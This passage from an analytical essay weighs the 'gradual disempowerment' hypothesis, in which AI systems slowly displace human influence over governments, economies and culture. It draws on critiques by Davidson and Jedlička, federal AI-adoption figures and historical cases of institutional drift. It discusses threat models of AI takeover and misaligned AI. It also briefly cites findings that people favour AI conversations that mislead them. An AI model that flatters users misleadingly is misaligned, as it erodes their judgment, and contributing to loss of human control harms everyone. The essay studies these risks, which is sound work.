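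These findings are not direct evidence for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because a person who takes bad advice about a relationship still has a job and a vote. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote that paper and also worked on this study, which suggests a link. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI. If such teams win because they are faster, but their work does not reflect the values of the people in them, important work could move away from human values while people still nominally do it. Nobody has tested this. The study also distinguishes losing a skill from losing influence, since someone who relies on GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still go where they want.

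### Evidence from government

Most of the evidence about institutions measures AI adoption. FedScoop reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, almost 70 per cent more than in 2024 and over six times as many as in 2023. In a count like this, a tool that tidies up emails carries the same weight as one that decides who receives a benefit.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on the same kind of inventory, jobs data and interviews. It finds that adoption has accelerated, but that a few large agencies account for most of it and bottlenecks remain. This fits the early part of the argument, in which institutions hand over more work each year. It also suggests that governments do so unevenly, which leaves more time to respond. To test the later premises, researchers would need to know how many decisions officials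 can still overturn and how long each agency could work without its AI.

### Delegation, ownership and power

Tom Davidson finds parts of the argument valuable, but he objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can hand decisions to AI without losing control. An AI that faithfully pursues people's interests could give them more control over what happens, because people are often selfish or incompetent. He thinks that not handing decisions to such an AI could be a grave mistake. In the imaginary ministry, a minister who could ask for the reasons behind every rejected claim would know more than any earlier minister did.

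Whether this is reassuring depends on whose interests the AI pursues. If government AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up signing whatever the institution requires. If it serves the president personally, the result is closer to dictatorship. Davidson's answer works much better for a person who owns the AI and can replace it than for a claimant.

Davidson also doubts the economic part of the argument. Even if people no longer earn wages, some will still own capital that AI can invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI earns. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that people can own an income in name without controlling it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes, for example, but the King doesn't decide how to spend them.

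Jan Kulveit's follow-up, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, gives a broader reply to critics who say that states can regulate the economy, culture can influence states, and economic power can shape culture. Kulveit accepts each point but argues that each relies on another system to keep serving people, when all three would need people less. This is a good reply to anyone who expects one system to rescue the others. It doesn't show that all three will fail, since systems that currently serve people could also help one another keep doing so.

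Losses of human influence in different systems can reinforce each other without growing indefinitely. Suppose that each point of influence people lose in one system makes them lose *k* points elsewhere, then *k*² points after that, and so on. The total loss is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.5, an initial loss of one point levels off at a total of two. The losses grow without limit only if *k* is 1 or more, and nobody has measured *k*.

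In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues in effect that *k* is lower than the hypothesis assumes. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes things worse and leave out resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters used a strike to demand rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to produce different outcomes from those in the United States, rather than one "global and permanent" loss.

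His examples also show a limit to resistance. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and the third premise is that AI will end that need. People can still vote, boycott and protest, but they would have the most bargaining power early on, when they have the least reason to use it. Jedlička's own account of lock-in likewise suggests that resistance gets harder with time, because choices like Britain's 1846 law settling its railway "gauge war" become hard to undo once everyone has built around them.

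Davidson's main objection is that other dangers matter more. He can imagine everyone losing power even if AI does what its developers intend, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He finds it hard to see how a few dozen political and business leaders, with truthful AI to advise them, would fail to notice that they were losing control or fail to agree to stop it. A commenter on the original post, *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly expects the process to leave power with a few people or with plainly misaligned AI.

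Duvenaud replied, in an interview with Wiblin, that English aristocrats could see the Industrial Revolution coming and still captured little of the new wealth, and that kings with absolute power ended up as figureheads. The kings are a weak example of gradual loss. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne in a revolution, so both knew that someone was taking their power. The aristocrats fit better, because they kept their land while its importance declined.

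The remedies depend on whether power ends up with a few owners or with nobody, though the difference may matter little to most people. Competition law and constitutional limits could prevent a few people from taking control, but they would do less about a process that no one directs. Cowen thinks checks and balances will prevail because AI systems in rival countries are unlikely to collude. This is a reason to doubt a coordinated takeover, but gradual disempowerment doesn't need collusion, and rivalry between the countries could even speed it up.

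### Would people respond in time?

Davidson also argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it, so most of the work can wait until signs of it appear. The history of drift is the best evidence against this. NASA had nine years between the first test of the booster joint and the loss of Challenger, but it used that time to justify continuing to fly. Barkett and colleagues recall an older dilemma, that people understand a technology's effects only after it has spread and become harder to control.

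But NASA's engineers were a small group with a shared schedule, while a society has courts, journalists and opposition parties that gain from exposing a failure. They ended Robodebt, but it took about four years, and they relied on people who could work out for themselves that the debts were wrong. Waiting is reasonable while such people remain, but much riskier once they are gone.

Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the hypothesis suggests how the response could fail. People might come to prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks, and treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes give favourable ratings to conversations that could mislead them, which is slight evidence for this.

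### Which parts need political economy

Drift models explain the fourth premise best within a single organization. They show why a ministry would approve each step, why its service figures would look good throughout, and why its auditors might not object. They also suggest what to measure before the change becomes hard to reverse.

They explain much less about the second and fifth premises. Whether a government keeps serving people whose work it doesn't need depends on who owns the AI, who pays taxes, who commands the police and whether elections can still remove a leader. These are questions for political economy, the study of how power and wealth shape each other. A deliberate seizure of power is also a political problem, and misaligned AI is partly a technical one.

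One way to tell drift from a conflict of interest is to see how people respond when they learn of the loss. Suppose a random check finds that the ministry's AI wrongly rejects one appeal in ten. If officials are surprised and bring back human hearings, they had drifted. If they already knew, or if the finance ministry and the supplier block the hearings because they profit from the current system, the problem is a conflict of interest. In that case, better indicators will not help the claimants, who will need votes, courts or allies.
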